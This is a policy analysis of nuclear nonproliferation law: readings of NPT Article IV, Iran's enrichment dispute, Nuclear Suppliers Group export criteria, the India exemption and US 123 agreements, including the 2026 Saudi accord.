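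Ford accepts that the wording of Article IV does not rule out the wide reading, and that both readings may be legally tenable. He also sees weaknesses in a stronger version of his argument, which holds that the treaty prohibits whatever inspectors cannot adequately safeguard. That version would cast doubt on the legality of plants that Japan already has. His preferred version, with neither a right to enrich nor a general ban, is closer to Joyner's position than the language of the debate suggests, because a state that breaks no rule by enriching is free to enrich, whether or not that freedom is called a right. Ford mainly adds that other governments may properly try to stop it by refusing technology and by persuasion.

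American policy has not consistently followed one reading of the treaty. The United States has long argued that Article IV includes no right to enrich or reprocess, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is Trump Jeopardizing Nonproliferation Efforts to Get A Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026). In 2004 President George W. Bush said he opposed selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without a full-scale, working plant, and the State Department's John Bolton denied that the treaty gave states any right to it. A 2005 American paper took the middle position that the treaty "neither guarantees nor prohibits" any particular fuel-cycle facility.

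In 2007 the US Energy Department published a statement that all treaty members "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes". The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this a mistake and asked for clarification. The State Department took four months to reply and did not answer the question. Sokolski wrote in 2010 that most foreign ministries, including the State Department, accepted the broad reading of the treaty, which includes this right. The agreement now proposed with Saudi Arabia also appears not to rule out enrichment there.

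### Whether breaking safeguards suspends the right

Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II but does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. Read literally, it would let a member hide nuclear material from inspectors and keep its right to peaceful use, as long as it was not seeking a weapon. Members have since closed most of this gap. The final document of their 2000 review conference described the right as subject to Articles I, II and III, and the Non-Aligned Movement used the same formula at its 2006 summit. Iran belongs to the movement, so it cannot easily argue that safeguards are irrelevant.

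The treaty still gives nobody the power to declare the right suspended, and it has no rule for when the right would return. Goodman approaches the problem through evidence. Governments presume that inspected nuclear activities are peaceful, and a state that diverts material or works in secret forfeits that presumption. George Perkovich took a similar view for the Carnegie Endowment in 2006, when he wrote that the IAEA needed Iran to provide answers that would lift the suspicion about its hidden work.

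This is probably the most workable answer. A bookkeeping error at a Japanese plant would not make enrichment there unlawful, because nobody would infer a weapons programme from it. A government that had concealed its work for years would bear a heavy burden to show what it was doing. That burden could end once the inspectors had their answers, so a past violation would not permanently bar a state from enriching.

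### Iran from concealment to war

Iran had a centrifuge programme by 1985 and obtained designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It did not report this work to the IAEA, and much of the programme became public only in August 2002. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards obligations. Under Ford's reading of the treaty, Iran has no right to enrich. Under Joyner's reading, Iran could have enriched openly, but that freedom does not excuse the concealment.

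In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and in December, after Iran refused, it imposed sanctions. The UN Charter obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions and gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. Iran therefore had to stop even if Joyner's reading of Article IV was correct. It did not, and by 2010 three resolutions had imposed sanctions and required a halt, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NPT 101*. The Council demanded only a suspension, so it left open whether Iran would have a right to enrich after the crisis.

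The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, but only to 3.67 percent for fifteen years. As part of the deal, the Security Council ended its earlier resolutions on Iran. Pandey (2026) argues that the deal normalised Iranian enrichment under safeguards. It did so politically, but its legal effect was smaller because the parties stated that it set no precedent for rights and obligations under the treaty. Iran could describe the cap as a voluntary limit on its right to enrich, while the United States could describe it as permission for something Iran had no right to do.

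After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran abandoned the deal's cap on enrichment. The NPT sets no such cap, so even enriching to 60 percent did not in itself violate the treaty. That level still counts as evidence of purpose, because power reactors do not need uranium enriched nearly that much. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore earlier UN Security Council resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China deny that the move was valid.

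By then the United States was demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether. In June 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called the right to enrich a "red line", according to Rudaw. In November, five months after the bombing of the enrichment plants, Iran still defended that right, but its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the country was not enriching at all (Shelton, 2025, *Iran foreign minister says Tehran not enriching uranium*).

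The war that began on 28 February 2026 did not settle the disagreement. The United States still resists any deal that does not end Iranian enrichment and send the stockpile abroad, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. Article IV does not forbid the United States from asking for this, since a state can agree to give up a freedom. An imposed and permanent ban would be harder to reconcile with the words "without discrimination", because other non-nuclear-weapon members would go on enriching. The United States would have to argue that Iran's record sets it apart, and that argument will weaken if the IAEA ever accounts for Iran's past work and its missing uranium. Some proposals try to avoid the choice by having Iran share an enrichment plant with its neighbours.

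Iran also argues that the attacks on its plants violated its rights under the treaty. Article IV is a poor basis for this complaint, because it concerns how the treaty affects peaceful nuclear work and has no rule about bombing. The UN Charter's rules on the use of force apply whether or not Iran had a right to enrich, so proving that it had no such right would not make the attacks lawful.

### The exchange of December 2026

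At a conference in Doha on 5 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a compromise in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to shipping and the United States would accept Iranian enrichment for civilian purposes. He said the NPT allowed such enrichment up to a certain level, which the Jerusalem Post quotes as 3.75 percent. Al Jazeera's article, which the Grenada Chronicle carried as *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), quotes it as "three point something percent". The treaty contains no such figure, and analysts told Al Jazeera that Guterres may have been thinking of the 3.67 percent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

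Iranian state media at first reported the speech as a success, in Press TV's *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026). The next day Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna objected to the figure, writing that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes. It gave as examples 20 percent for radioisotopes and more than 20 percent for naval propulsion. On 7 December Iran added that it was not for Guterres to recognise its right or decide the level of enrichment, according to ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026).

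The mission was right that the treaty sets no ceiling, but naval propulsion was an awkward example. Article II does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon member to build a nuclear-powered submarine, because a reactor is not an explosive. Yet Article IV protects only "peaceful purposes", and powering a warship is hard to count as one of them. A state enriching uranium for submarines would therefore rely on its general freedom to do what the treaty does not forbid, without the added protection of Article IV. The standard safeguards agreement also lets a state withdraw nuclear material, which could include highly enriched uranium, from normal inspection while a naval reactor uses it.

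*Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that the mission also said no other binding international instrument sets a ceiling of 3 percent. This is literally true. But if the Security Council resolutions restored in 2025 are in force, as the United States and the three European governments hold, Iran is currently barred from enriching uranium at all, even if its reading of Article IV is entirely correct.

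## How supplier states decide who may buy enrichment technology

A state that cannot build its own centrifuges has to find a seller, and most sellers follow export rules that governments have developed since the early 1970s from one sentence of the treaty. These rules specifically cover enrichment and reprocessing technology and set out who may buy it.

### From one sentence to a list of goods

The safeguards condition in Article III(2) covers nuclear material and any equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, a term that includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty does not list this equipment. A centrifuge rotor clearly qualifies, but many valves and pumps would work equally well in a chemical factory, and a country that licensed them strictly could lose orders to one that did not.

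Fifteen exporting states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on rules for nuclear exports. They became known as the Zangger Committee, after their chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. CNS's *Export Controls* (2026), part of a briefing book from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, includes the committee's own account. The members wanted a common definition of the material and equipment to be controlled, and conditions of supply that would preserve "fair commercial competition". They wrote two memoranda, one on material and one on equipment, and in 1974 most of them notified the IAEA that they would follow both. Together the memoranda are called the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

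A buyer outside the treaty must not use the goods, or any nuclear material made with them, for explosives, and must accept IAEA safeguards on them. It also must not pass them on to another non-party that refuses safeguards.

The list has grown longer and more exact. The committee added detail on gas centrifuges in 1984, and in 1994 it made its largest expansion, adding lasers and several other ways of enriching uranium. When the committee added plants for producing heavy water, which some reactors need, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that Article III(2) did not cover them and that listing them would in effect modify the treaty. MCIS and CNS's *Export Controls* (2010), an earlier edition of the briefing book, records that the three agreed to control these plants anyway, but under a separate set of guidelines.

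Even a complete list left two large gaps. First, safeguards applied to the goods sold, not to the whole country, so a non-party could accept inspectors at a reactor it had bought and keep them out of everything it had built itself. Second, Article III(2) covers material and equipment but not technology, such as the design of a plant. Argentina's *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) pointed out this second gap at the treaty's 2026 review conference.

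### India's test and the rule of 1992

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. India was not a party to the treaty, so it had broken none of the treaty's rules.

Exporters were meanwhile negotiating to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil. According to Fred McGoldrick, a former American nuclear negotiator, none of these buyers had a commercial reason to want it (*Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, 2011). In 1975 the United States brought the main exporters together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part, although it had not yet joined the treaty or the Zangger Committee.

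The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, covered technology as well as goods. They also required that if a country bought an enrichment plant and then built another of the same type within an agreed period, the second plant had to be under safeguards too. France in 1976 and West Germany in 1977 had already gone further on their own by announcing that they would stop exporting reprocessing plants.

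A supplier could still sell India a reactor, as long as inspectors had access to that reactor. The group closed this gap in April 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Under what is now paragraph 4 of the guidelines, a non-nuclear-weapon state can buy listed goods only if it has accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Suppliers adopted as policy the stricter reading of Article III(2), a reading they had failed to agree on in the 1970s. The rule shut India, Pakistan and Israel out of most nuclear trade. The group also began to control dual-use goods, meaning ordinary industrial products that could help a weapons programme, because Iraq had bought many of them.

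The 1992 rule had two exceptions, and Russia used both to supply India. One covered goods essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia cited it in 2001 to send 57 tons of fuel to the Indian power station at Tarapur. Other members generally understood this exception to be for preventing an imminent radiological disaster, as Andrea Viski explains in *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2012). The other exception covered agreements made before the rule took effect. Russia used it to sell India reactors under a general cooperation agreement from 1988, which, according to McGoldrick, contained no commitment to supply anything. Other members objected but could do nothing more.

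### From restraint to criteria

For enrichment and reprocessing plants, the older guidelines relied mostly on suppliers' self-control. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003) called for suppliers to "exercise restraint" and to encourage buyers to accept joint ownership of a plant. The buyer of an enrichment plant had to agree not to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. The text did not identify any state that should be refused such a plant.

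The call for restraint ruled out little. In 1995 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, secretly agreed to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant. Russia could have argued that the sale was consistent with restraint, because Iran was a treaty member with comprehensive safeguards and its own centrifuge work was still secret. Russia dropped the plan because the United States objected.

In 2004 President Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban sales of enrichment technology to states without a full-scale working plant. This would have divided states by what they owned on a particular date, much as the treaty's 1967 cut-off does for weapons. Most members rejected the ban. France suggested criteria that any state could in principle meet, and the United States accepted that approach after holding out for four years.

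Agreement on the criteria took three more years. The United States wanted suppliers to sell plants as "black boxes", which the buyer could run but not copy. Canada objected because it hoped to buy centrifuge technology and improve on it. Turkey opposed a test of regional stability, fearing that suppliers would refuse to sell to it because of its neighbours. South Africa wanted no condition beyond membership of the treaty. The group adopted a compromise in June 2011 that revised paragraphs 6 and 7.

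Under paragraph 6 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets all six of these criteria:

1. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
2. It has no serious safeguards breach before the IAEA's Board, no outstanding demand from the Board for further steps, and no IAEA report that safeguards cannot currently be carried out there.
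3. It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier's government that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export.
5. It has promised the supplier to protect the plant physically to an agreed standard.
6. It is committed to the IAEA's safety standards and adheres to the accepted safety conventions.

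A state that meets the criteria is eligible to buy, but no supplier is obliged to sell to it. Suppliers may also consider, "at their national discretion, any relevant factors". Viski interprets this phrase as a reference to the tests that Turkey and others had opposed, such as regional stability and whether the buyer has a credible reason to want the plant. If so, Turkey gained less than it seems, because a supplier can still refuse to sell to it on account of its neighbours, even though the guidelines no longer tell suppliers to consider them.

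The buyer must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Until the Protocol is in force, suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA are enough, including a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. This wording accommodates Argentina and Brazil, which had refused to sign a Protocol.

Under paragraph 7, which covers only enrichment, the supplier should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, and should as far as practicable design the plant so that it cannot. The older text let the supplier consent to higher levels, but the current text does not mention this. The supplier should also avoid handing over the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the machines, and should sell on terms that do not permit or enable copying.

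Before 2011, Russia had already supplied centrifuge plants to China on such terms, and the European firm Urenco had done the same for its plant in the United States. McGoldrick doubts that a black box would always stay closed, since a government could seize the plant and take a centrifuge apart. He adds that an Australian laser method sold to General Electric is hard to supply as a black box because operators must constantly tend the lasers. The rule against copying applies in full only to methods that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Partners may develop newer methods together, but they must apply the rule, or an equivalent, before they deploy a prototype.

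### India, Iran and Brazil as buyers

Suppose that India, Iran and Brazil each asked a member of the group for a centrifuge plant today.

| Condition | India | Iran | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty membership and compliance | Fails, as a non-party | Member, but its compliance is in dispute | Meets it |
| Safeguards record | No serious breach reported | Fails | Meets it |
| Export controls | Probably meets it | Probably fails | Meets it, as a member of the group |
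| Agreement with the supplier, physical protection, safety | Depends largely on the deal | Depends largely on the deal | Depends largely on the deal |
| Comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocol | Fails, because some of its plants are closed to inspectors | Fails, because it has no Protocol in force | Meets it through the regional arrangement |

India fails on treaty membership alone, and it could not join the treaty without giving up its arsenal.

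Iran's unaccounted-for uranium counts against its safeguards record, but the safeguards criterion would cease to apply if the IAEA's Board or the Security Council later decided that there were adequate assurances about the country's programme. If Iran also brought the Additional Protocol into force and followed the group's export rules, it could become eligible. India could not, because the rule favours the treaty's members, which may seem perverse to a supplier that trusts India more than Iran.

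Iran's position is currently worse than the table suggests. When the Board finds a state in noncompliance, or decides that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the group's members support suspending all listed exports to that state, not only enrichment technology. Each government, or the Security Council, still decides whether to suspend exports.

Brazil meets the criteria, though its inspection arrangements are weaker than the Additional Protocol. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have run a joint inspectorate, ABACC, which inspects both countries alongside the IAEA. McGoldrick notes that, unlike the Protocol, this arrangement does not give inspectors additional access to look for undeclared activities. The governments also read the compromise differently. Viski thinks the words "pending this" imply that Brazil should eventually sign a Protocol, while ABACC announced that the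 group had recognised its arrangement as an alternative to one.

A cautious supplier could still refuse to sell Brazil a plant, because it has to make sure that the plant is for "peaceful purposes only" and Brazil also enriches uranium for naval fuel. Brazil might not want the plant anyway, since it already has its own centrifuges and would not be allowed to study the ones it bought.

### The 2008 exemption for India

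In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear cooperation, which the 1992 rule did not allow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from that rule in September 2008 without requiring it to join the treaty or open all its plants to inspectors. India promised to place its civilian facilities under safeguards, including 14 of its 22 power reactors, and to sign an Additional Protocol. It also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the group's export rules and not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it.

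Supporters of the exemption could point out that more than thirty years of restrictions had not persuaded India to disarm. An exemption would at least place more of India's reactors under inspection and secure its cooperation on exports. The second benefit is more valuable because India can supply nuclear technology to others. The group obtained India's commitment to cooperate on exports without giving it a vote.

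Critics replied that India had gained the main benefit of membership without giving up its weapons. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had all accepted comprehensive safeguards, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs. India instead decided which plants to call civilian and kept others for its weapons programme. Imported fuel could also free Indian uranium for weapons, even if inspectors accounted for all the imports.

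The critics are more convincing about what the exemption did to the three-class structure, though both sides have a point. The 1992 rule had required a buyer to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and the group waived this for India, which had never accepted it. The inspections that India did allow were a real gain, but they could not show what it was doing in the plants it had left out.

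The exemption also reopened a gap that the rule against copying had closed. The group deleted that rule in 1992 because every future buyer would have safeguards on all its plants. McGoldrick observes that this was no longer true once India was exempt. India could in principle have bought an inspected enrichment plant and built an uninspected copy of it.

Enrichment sales remained subject to paragraphs 6 and 7, which in 2008 required only restraint. India therefore had reason to worry when the group proposed to restrict such sales to treaty members. India held that the exemption entitled it to cooperation on the whole fuel cycle, and in 2010 it reportedly pressed Russia, France and Germany to delay a decision. After the group adopted the new criteria, the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said they would not prevent France from selling India enrichment or reprocessing technology. The United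 States said the change did not detract from its commitment to "full civil nuclear cooperation" with India. When Viski reviewed India's existing agreements with France, the United States and Russia in 2012, none included such a sale.

Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's but did not get one, so it bought reactors from China instead. China had joined the group in 2004 and argued that the sales fell under an earlier agreement with Pakistan. McGoldrick considered this claim dubious. China built two more reactors at Chashma and two larger ones near Karachi. The Indian exemption probably made it harder for other members to object, but it did not create the exception for old agreements, which Russia had already used to supply India.

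India applied to join the group in 2016, with American support, and Pakistan applied within days. Admission needs the agreement of every member, and China objected to admitting a state outside the treaty. The group still had 48 member governments in May 2026, according to its slides for that year's treaty review conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026)), and India was not among them. Any member can also block a change to the guidelines, so if India had joined before 2011, it could have vetoed the criterion that now excludes it from buying enrichment technology.

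### Rules that bind no one in law

The guidelines are political commitments, most of them worded as what suppliers "should" do. Each government interprets them and issues its own export licences. The group does not approve or reject sales, and it does not penalise a government that other members think has misread the guidelines. A company can break its country's law by exporting centrifuges without a licence, but the guidelines do not legally bind the government that decides whether to grant one. Members of the European Union have less freedom, because EU law requires their export decisions to respect the commitments they have made in such groups.

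Article III(2), by contrast, is binding. If Russia sold Iran a centrifuge plant without safeguards, it would violate the treaty. If it sold the same plant under safeguards, it would go against the group's guidelines but not Article III(2). (The Security Council resolutions restored in 2025 might also forbid the sale, though Russia denies that they are in force.)

Any change to the guidelines requires unanimous consent, so one government can hold up a stricter rule. This is partly why the enrichment criteria took seven years. The same requirement now prevents a majority from relaxing the criteria for a favoured customer.

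The supplier states wrote these rules, and some governments outside their group regard it as a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, because a country that sells enriched uranium profits when its customers cannot make their own. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear work on the grounds of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". Ellen Tauscher, then a senior State Department official, conceded the same year that the United States, by trying to get a ban, had created the impression of a suppliers' cartel and made other countries want the technology more.

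Canada, Turkey, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa all belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the 2011 negotiations, and all wanted to keep open the option of acquiring enrichment technology or to limit the conditions on buying it. Several of them won changes, so the word "cartel" does not describe those negotiations well. The complaint that the group acts as a cartel is stronger from countries that had no vote, some of which want one. Namibia, which exports uranium but has no enrichment plant, decided in 2025 to lobby for its application to join (*Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

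The Nuclear Suppliers Group has announced no change to the enrichment criteria in 2025 or 2026. According to Tropepi, a 2024 review of enrichment technology and commercial practices concluded that the arrangements for new methods could stay as they were. DIRCO's *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), which summarizes the July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, mentions no new enrichment rule or new member. The only change the group lists from that meeting concerns turboexpanders, a type of cooling machine on the dual-use list. The IAEA published the updated guidelines on 21 April 2026. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, revised its own list in November 2025 to exempt heavy water that is not meant for reactors.

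The criteria have been tested little in practice. Viski found no case since the group's founding of a state acquiring enrichment or reprocessing technology by openly importing it from a supplier. The proposed American agreement with Saudi Arabia, which appears to leave open the possibility of enrichment, could lead to the first such case.

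## Consent rights in United States nuclear agreements

A government that buys nuclear technology from the United States has to satisfy the suppliers' guidelines and also American law, which, unlike the guidelines, is binding. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement between the two governments before American companies can export reactors, major reactor parts or nuclear material. This "123 agreement" gives the United States a say over the exports, and over much of what the buyer makes with them, long after the sale.

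### What the law requires

Congress wrote most of the current conditions in 1978, four years after India's test. The Arms Control Association lists nine. A non-nuclear-weapon state has to accept:

1. permanent safeguards on everything transferred
2. IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities
3. a ban on using the transfers for explosives or any other military purpose
4. an American right to demand the goods back if it tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement
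5. American consent before it passes anything on to a third country
6. adequate physical protection
7. American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material
8. American approval of where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium
9. the same conditions on material and plants that it produces with sensitive American technology.

The right to demand the goods back would be hard to use, because a reactor that has run for a year is too radioactive to ship home. The consent rights are more practical because they apply before the buyer acts. None of the nine conditions requires a partner to give up enrichment or reprocessing altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). The conditions also don't require an Additional Protocol.

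Unlike a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, a 123 agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress. The president submits the text with an assessment of the proliferation risks and a formal finding that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to American security. Two committees then have 30 days of continuous session to examine it, and Congress as a whole has another 60. The agreement can take effect when that time runs out unless both houses pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

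When the president exempts a partner from one of the nine conditions, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it. India needed an exemption because it has never accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and Congress passed a special law for it in 2006.

If a partner has no Additional Protocol, a law for the 2020 fiscal year requires the president to first report to Congress on how the agreement would serve American security and not contribute to proliferation. Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* says the Saudi agreement is the first to need such a report.

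### How consent follows the material

If a power company in a partner country uses American uranium in its reactor, it needs American consent to separate the plutonium that forms in the fuel. It also needs consent if the uranium came from Kazakhstan but the reactor came from the United States. If it wants to send the used fuel to France for reprocessing, it needs consent for the shipment as well.

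These rights can also apply to other countries' sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, foreign companies' nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia might need American consent if they contain American technology. This matters to South Korea, whose reactors are based on American designs. The United Arab Emirates, for example, concluded a 123 agreement with the United States even though South Korea was to help build its Barakah power station. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that an American official considers the requirements attached to exported technology to be standard export-control matters.

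However, consent rights cover only the supplied goods and what comes out of them, not the country as a whole. A partner that enriches its own uranium in centrifuges of its own design does not need American permission under the nine conditions. To prevent that as well, the United States has to negotiate a broader promise.

### Japan, the Emirates and South Korea

Japan, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are all non-nuclear-weapon states with the same duties under the treaty, but their terms with the United States differ widely.

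| Partner | Enrichment | Reprocessing | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Runs its own plant | Advance consent | In force |
| United Arab Emirates | Gave it up | Gave it up | In force |
| South Korea | Below 20 percent, if a joint commission agrees | No general advance consent | In force |
| Saudi Arabia (proposed) | Up to 5 percent, and later just under 20, if both governments agree after studies | Only with American approval | Refuses it |

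In its 1988 agreement with Japan, the United States gave advance consent to the reprocessing of used fuel from Japan's civilian power programme, so Japan does not have to ask each time. Japan already had a working reprocessing plant at Tokai, and case-by-case approval had left it dependent on US decisions.

The Emirates had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to protect when they signed their agreement in 2009. The United States may end cooperation if the country has such a plant on its territory or engages in related activities there. This goes much further than a consent right, because it would apply even to an Emirati centrifuge plant that used no American material or technology. American officials and legislators call a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing the "gold standard", and members of Congress often use the term to include an Additional Protocol.

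American negotiators have not insisted on the gold standard everywhere. According to Just Security, Vietnam made only a political commitment to buy its fuel on the international market, because the United States was less worried about Vietnam. Varying the terms lets negotiators consider a country's record and region, which the treaty's classes do not reflect. It also makes it easy for a government to find a neighbour with better terms.

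South Korea has long compared itself with Japan. In the negotiations over its 2015 agreement, it asked for advance consent to enrich and reprocess but did not get it, as Kim (2026) recounts in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. The agreement instead set up a high-level U.S.-South Korean commission, which can allow South Korea to enrich uranium to less than 20 percent. South Korea had promised in a 1992 declaration with North Korea that neither would have enrichment or reprocessing plants, although North Korea later built both.

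The United States changed its position in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet issued after a summit between Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump, it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses, consistent with the existing agreement and American law. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme. The Arms Control Association says the programme will not include any transfer of American technology, so South Korea would have to develop centrifuges or buy them elsewhere.

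*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal negotiations on the summit's security and economic agreements opened in Seoul in early June 2026. Despite the two presidents' support, the South Korean news agency Newspim reported in mid-July that working-level talks on wider enrichment and reprocessing rights were moving much more slowly than expected.

The Saudi agreement followed within days, and an editorial in The Korea Times, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), compared the two cases. Neither country has permission to enrich, and Saudi Arabia's conditional path to permission is much like the one South Korea has had since 2015. The larger difference is that the United States might supply Saudi Arabia with the technology. The editorial's complaint is still understandable, because South Korea has run power reactors for decades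 and accepts the Additional Protocol, while Saudi Arabia has no power reactor and refuses the Protocol.

### What Saudi Arabia and the United States signed

In a non-binding memorandum of 2008, Saudi Arabia said it intended to rely on the international market for nuclear fuel instead of pursuing enrichment and reprocessing. By 2019 its energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment. Talks under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden stalled over American demands that Saudi Arabia forgo enrichment and reprocessing and adopt the Additional Protocol. The second Trump administration dropped both demands.

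Trump approved the agreement on 16 July 2026. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed it on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

The agreement would last 30 years and allow American companies to supply Saudi Arabia with reactors, fuel and information about the fuel cycle. Saudi Arabia would need American consent to pass these on or to reprocess used fuel.

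Once the agreement takes effect, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would be commercially viable. After that, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", up to 5 percent. The limit could rise after a second study to just under 20 percent, a level that some newer reactors use. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from a Washington research institute that opposes the agreement, points out that enriching uranium to even 5 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapon-grade.

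The published text does not specify who would run the plant. Press reports have described a "black box" that Americans would build and operate, but the agreement contains no such terms. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. Two side letters remain classified and may cover both points. If the ten-year wait exists, an American refusal would only postpone Saudi enrichment, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require Saudi Arabia to wait.

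The day after the Saudi agreement was signed, Trump wrote on social media that it did not allow enrichment and was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. *Trump says Saudi nuclear pact requires kingdom to normalize Israel relations* (Binkley, Madhani and Price, 2026) also cites a person familiar with the agreement who said it could lead to an enrichment plant. The text sent to Congress a month later includes a path to enrichment and does not mention the Accords.

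Trump's statement about enrichment is only partly consistent with the text. The agreement does not authorise a plant, and Trump could refuse to approve one. But the agreement does not prohibit enrichment, an omission the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC (2026) objected to, and it would outlast Trump's presidency by decades. If it takes effect in December 2026, the two-year study would end only weeks before Trump's term does. A later president could then agree to enrichment in writing without amending the agreement.

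### The substitute for the Additional Protocol

The United States negotiated a separate safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the Protocol. IAEA inspectors would carry it out, and the agency's Board of Governors would have to approve it before nuclear cooperation could begin. Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work and a list of "covered sites", where it cooperates with the United States. Inspectors could visit those sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples.

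The arrangement resembles the Additional Protocol at the covered sites but adds little elsewhere. Uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia ran without American help would apparently fall outside it, and inspectors would gain no right to visit a suspected undeclared site. If a visit to a covered site left a question unresolved, the two governments would consult the IAEA on what to do next. The arrangement would therefore be reasonably good at detecting the diversion of American material but poor at finding a secret plant, the same weakness that Iraq's secret program exposed in 1991.

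Saudi Arabia objects to the Protocol on grounds of sovereignty and believes it would let inspectors go anywhere in the country. Just Security replies that the agency can inspect a suspected facility only if it has substantial information pointing to suspicious nuclear activity. By FDD's count, 51 of the countries that have 123 agreements with the United States have a Protocol in force, and only two, evidently Argentina and Brazil, do not.

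The missing Protocol also matters under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria for selling enrichment technology. Applying the exception that accommodates Argentina and Brazil to Saudi Arabia would be strained, because it covers buyers "pending" a Protocol and Saudi Arabia refuses to adopt one. Argentina and Brazil have not adopted one either, but their joint inspectorate covers all the nuclear material in both countries. The administration could still argue that the Saudi safeguards agreement qualifies because the IAEA would apply it and the IAEA's Board would approve it.

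Saudi Arabia has a simpler problem with another of the group's criteria, effective export controls. According to the administration's own proliferation assessment, the country "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia could fix this with new legislation during the two-year study, but the missing Protocol would remain an obstacle unless Saudi policy changed.

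The United States has not gone against the guidelines so far, because they apply when a government authorises a transfer, and signing the agreement does not authorise one. If it later approved a centrifuge plant for Saudi Arabia while the country had no Protocol, it would be disregarding a condition it had pushed the group to adopt. According to the Arms Control Association, the assessment sent to Congress does not address this conflict.

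### The case for the agreement

The administration defends the agreement partly on commercial grounds. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies were already bidding to build Saudi Arabia's first two power reactors. "We're not the only show in town," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in July, adding that the government wanted Saudi Arabia to pick American companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American jobs and exports, and also presents the agreement as a gain for nonproliferation.

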